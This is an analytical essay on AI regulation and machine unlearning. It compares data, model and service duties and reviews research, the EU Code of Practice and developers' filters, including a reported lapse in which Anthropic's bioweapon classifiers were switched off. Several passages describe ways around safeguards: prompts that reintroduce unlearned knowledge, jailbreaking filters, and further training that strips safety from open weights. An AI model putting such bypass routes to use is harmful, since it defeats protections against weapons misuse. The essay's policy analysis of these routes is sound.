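How much ununlearning matters to a regulator depends on what the rule in question forbids. As an invented illustration, suppose that a country wants to stop AI models from helping people make a fictional poison called veltrin. Its lawyers could write the rule in three ways:

- A data duty: no document about making veltrin may have shaped the model's weights.
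- A model duty: the model must be unable to help anyone make veltrin, whatever the prompt contains.
- A service duty: the product that the company offers to its customers must not help anyone make veltrin.

Exact unlearning meets the data duty by definition, as long as the developer finds all the documents. RMU would not meet that duty even if it worked perfectly, because the documents shaped the weights.

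Exact unlearning does not meet the model duty, because a user can describe veltrin in terms of the ordinary chemistry the model needs for permitted work. Circuit breaking comes closer, but further training undoes it. Perhaps no method can meet this duty for a general-purpose model, since "whatever the prompt contains" includes prompts nobody has thought of yet. A legislature that adopted this wording might ban capable models without meaning to.

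Exact unlearning helps a company meet the service duty but is not enough on its own. The company controls everything around the model, so it can screen prompts and answers, check who its customers are, keep logs and close accounts. If a request gets past these safeguards, a model that never learned about veltrin can reveal less about it, though it may still help a customer who includes a description of it in the prompt.

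Shumailov and colleagues state their problem as a model duty, but the filtering they recommend is mostly a way to meet a service duty.

### Removal and suppression in privacy, copyright and safety

Cooper and colleagues present the fullest version of this argument for policymakers. A shorter version of their paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2025. The 37 co-authors include computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers. Five of them also co-wrote *UnUnlearning*, so the two papers' agreement is not independent confirmation.

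They separate removal, which concerns training data's effect on the weights, from suppression, which concerns the model's outputs. Suppression can't replace removal when the law is concerned with what a company trained on. Someone who never agreed to the use of their medical records has a complaint even if the model never repeats a word of them. Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either, because a model can combine what remains. Gray and Smith (2025), in *Technologist Roundtable*, give an example. If one sentence in the training data places Lucy at John's house on Saturday, and another places John's house in Washington, the data imply that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday, although no single document contains that fact for a developer to delete.

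CommonCanvas, an image generator, is a real example from copyright. Its developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, but these included people's own photographs of Mickey Mouse, and the model can still draw something that looks very like him. A developer could remove more material, but Cooper and colleagues point out that thoroughly removing Spiderman might also mean removing comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue, the same problem as with the tiger's stripes. The law also permits some uses of Spiderman, such as certain parodies, and no unlearning method can separate lawful uses from infringing ones.

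A filter that blocks Spiderman has to recognise him, so it probably has to learn from pictures of him. The developer can therefore remove Spiderman from the main model, but perhaps not from the whole product. The same would be true of veltrin. If the data duty covered every model a company trains, it could forbid the company to build the classifier that detects questions about the poison.

Cooper and colleagues relate ununlearning to a privacy case that *UnUnlearning* does not discuss. A developer retrains a model without one person's records, but the training data still include many similar people. A user types in the person's address and a few other details, and the model infers something about their health. A model cannot reliably infer a telephone number this way, but it might well infer a diagnosis, so exact unlearning protects privacy less completely than the telephone example suggests.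 By retraining, the developer still respects the person's wish not to have their data used.

Privacy law already contains something like both a data duty and a service duty. Many machine-learning researchers think the GDPR's right to erasure applies to trained models, which would make it a data duty, but Cooper and colleagues note that this reading is still in dispute. Under a 2019 ruling by the EU's highest court, Google had to keep certain links from appearing in the EU when people searched for a person's name, but it did not necessarily have to delete the underlying information. That requirement is close to a service duty, and unlearning would be a strange way to comply with it.

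On safety, Cooper and colleagues doubt that subjects such as synthetic biology have boundaries clear enough for a developer to remove them from a model. School chemistry teaches enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and few people would want a model that knows no school chemistry. An answer that is harmless in itself can also help someone cause harm, for example when a person who already has most of a recipe asks about one ordinary reaction. No requirement on a model, and probably none on a service, can cover every such case.

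They advise judges and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, rather than demand perfect results, and to stop hoping for a model that can do "everything but X". They compare this hope to what the computer scientist Ed Felten called the fallacy of the almost-general-purpose computer, since nobody has built a PC that runs every program except the harmful ones.

Reasonable efforts seem a sensible standard for privacy and copyright, where a court can usually order compensation for a single failure. They are less satisfactory for weapons, where one failure could kill many people. For weapons, a regulator also needs some point at which the developer may not release the model, however hard it has tried.

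Hutson, Whitney and Conrad take a similar position on privacy in *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law-review article that cites *UnUnlearning*. They treat unlearning as a partial remedy and want developers to combine methods. Developers would use exact unlearning for legally significant deletion requests, because it leaves a record that an auditor can check, and filters and prompts for everyday safety. They also want proportionate remedies, so a regulator would order the deletion of an entire model only for serious violations.

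In July 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, brought data protection regulators and academic experts together for the roundtable that Gray and Smith describe. Two of the four academics the Forum names had co-written the paper by Cooper and colleagues, so it is unsurprising that the meeting repeated much of that paper's analysis. More usefully, the experts agreed that developers were not routinely using exact or approximate unlearning, and that most relied on suppression filters.

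They argued that retraining is expensive, and that information inside a model is so tangled that removing facts about bioweapons might harm its general science or even its essay writing. A company could save up deletion requests for its next scheduled retraining, but one expert expected companies to retrain from scratch less often as their models mature. To make removal easier, some participants suggested training on safe material first and adding the riskier data later. A developer that saved a copy of the model just before adding the riskier data could then retrain from that copy. At least one expert disagreed with the emphasis on filters, arguing that people can jailbreak them and that what a model stores matters regardless of what it normally outputs.

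### What the European code asks of developers

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its safety chapter, found in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, concerns only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies.

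Measure 5.1 commits these companies to appropriate safety mitigations and gives examples. They include:

- filtering and cleaning the training data
- monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and outputs
- training the model to refuse some requests or to answer them unhelpfully
- limiting access at first, for instance to vetted users, or not releasing the weights for download.

The list doesn't name unlearning, but it ends with "other emerging safety mitigations", so a developer could still propose it. The general wording of the entry on training data would cover leaving out documents on virology, but its example addresses a different problem, data that might give a model bad habits, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

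None of this shows that *UnUnlearning* influenced the code. Developers were already using filters and refusal training, which is enough to explain why both are on the list.

Under the code's central obligation, a company may put a model on the market only if it has judged the risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for people getting around the mitigations. The mitigations must withstand jailbreaks and hostile further training, to a degree that depends on how the company distributes the model. The company must also describe the mitigations' limitations in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. A developer that relied on unlearning would therefore presumably have to explain that a prompt can reintroduce the unlearned knowledge. The argument of *UnUnlearning* fits these requirements better than it fits a ban on any particular method.

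According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may also comply with the AI Act by means other than the code, and the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026.

### What developers use in practice

Google DeepMind, where Ortiz-Jimenez worked when he co-wrote *UnUnlearning*, described its safeguards in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). They may include filters that steer the model's response to certain queries, further training to align its outputs with safety guidelines, and input filtering. The report's section on safety mitigations mentions neither unlearning nor pretraining data filtering. The *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, which covers the company's video model, similarly lists "advanced production filters" against unwanted outputs.

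The company forbids answers that give concrete help with an attack. It allows abstract or generic answers and anything a person could easily find in a textbook. The same test applies whether the knowledge came from the prompt or from training. The line between textbook knowledge and concrete help is close to the one that Shumailov and colleagues thought impossible to draw inside the weights, but a filter can at least draw it separately for each answer.

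Google DeepMind also tries to measure uplift. In one exercise, experts compared Gemini 3 Pro's help with what someone could find using only the internet, and found that the model mostly saved time. In November 2025, the company concluded that the model had not reached the level at which it would expect severe additional harm from biological or chemical weapons, and called its safeguards against those weapons precautionary. That conclusion does not apply to later models.

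Other developers describe similar tools. xAI says in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that it trains the model to refuse requests that may lead to foreseeable harm, especially those that would make chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons easier to develop. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate models, to detect dangerous biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote its definition of allowed content with advice from experts, then retrained the classifier to block fewer harmless requests, including legitimate questions from researchers. A developer can correct this kind of mistake by retraining the classifier, but correcting unlearning that removed too much means changing the main model again.

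Filters can also fail simply because they are not running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The company first deployed models with its blocking classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access through these platforms and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic concluded that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

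The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations. Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate attempts to test the model's defences. This is fairly reassuring, although a review for harmful biology could miss a well-disguised question.

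The classifiers may have been good at recognising dangerous text. They failed because someone could switch them off without noticing, and no setting can switch off pretraining data filtering. If Anthropic had left the most dangerous documents out of the training data, the contractors would have had a less knowledgeable model throughout those eleven months. But a contractor could still have put the missing knowledge in a prompt and used the model, and with the logging off, nobody would have seen the prompt at the time.

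### Where removal is still worth having

The case for removal is strongest for open-weight models. A company that publishes its weights no longer runs the service, so it can't screen prompts or close accounts, and a service duty would have to fall on whoever runs the model. As Cooper and colleagues note, businesses that build on such models have to add their own filters. Someone who wants to misuse the model at home won't add any. Refusal training offers little protection either, because anyone with access to the weights can remove most safeguards, as Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledges. Google DeepMind made this point about theft, and someone who steals a closed model's weights also gets them without the company's filters.

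The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to build protection into the weights before release. Of the methods tested in *Deep Ignorance*, pretraining data filtering held up best against further training. The title claim of *UnUnlearning* remains true here, but the remedy it recommends isn't available. If a model would still be too dangerous when a user supplies their own documents, the developer should not publish the weights. If it would be dangerous only because of what it knows, removing that knowledge may be enough to make publication acceptable.

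For models that a company runs itself, removal is worth having if it reduces the harm that gets past the other safeguards. Let m be the share of dangerous requests that the filters miss, and h the share of those missed requests that the model can answer usefully. The share of all dangerous requests that end in useful help is then

m × h.

Neither filtering requests nor removing knowledge from the model is sufficient by itself. In a hypothetical example, if the filters miss 2% of harmful requests and the model can help with half of those, 1% succeed. If removal lowers the share it can help with to one in ten, only 0.2% succeed.

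In practice the gain may be smaller, because h concerns only the requests that got past the filters. Those requests come disproportionately from skilled attackers, who are also the most able to supply the missing knowledge. But removal also makes dangerous requests easier to filter, because users have to put the dangerous material into the prompt, where a filter can scan it, instead of asking a short, vague question and letting the model fill in the rest. Disguising the material reduces this advantage, but it takes effort and understanding that many attackers lack.

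Ununlearning can even be useful to developers. O'Brien and colleagues point out in a footnote that a developer can supply a model's missing knowledge for trusted users only. For example, a company could leave advanced virology out of the training data and let the model consult a library of virology papers only when a vetted vaccine laboratory logs in.

Companies already separate users in a similar way, though not necessarily by removing knowledge. According to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Google is giving trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners wider access to its models and agents, and its safety framework treats these releases as restricted and low-risk.

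Such a library would protect only material that is hard to find elsewhere, because an untrusted user can paste in a published paper as easily as the company can. The model might also use what it reads there less well than a model that had studied the field in training, and the vaccine laboratory would then get worse help. The company would also have to vet people properly, which Anthropic's vendors often did not do.
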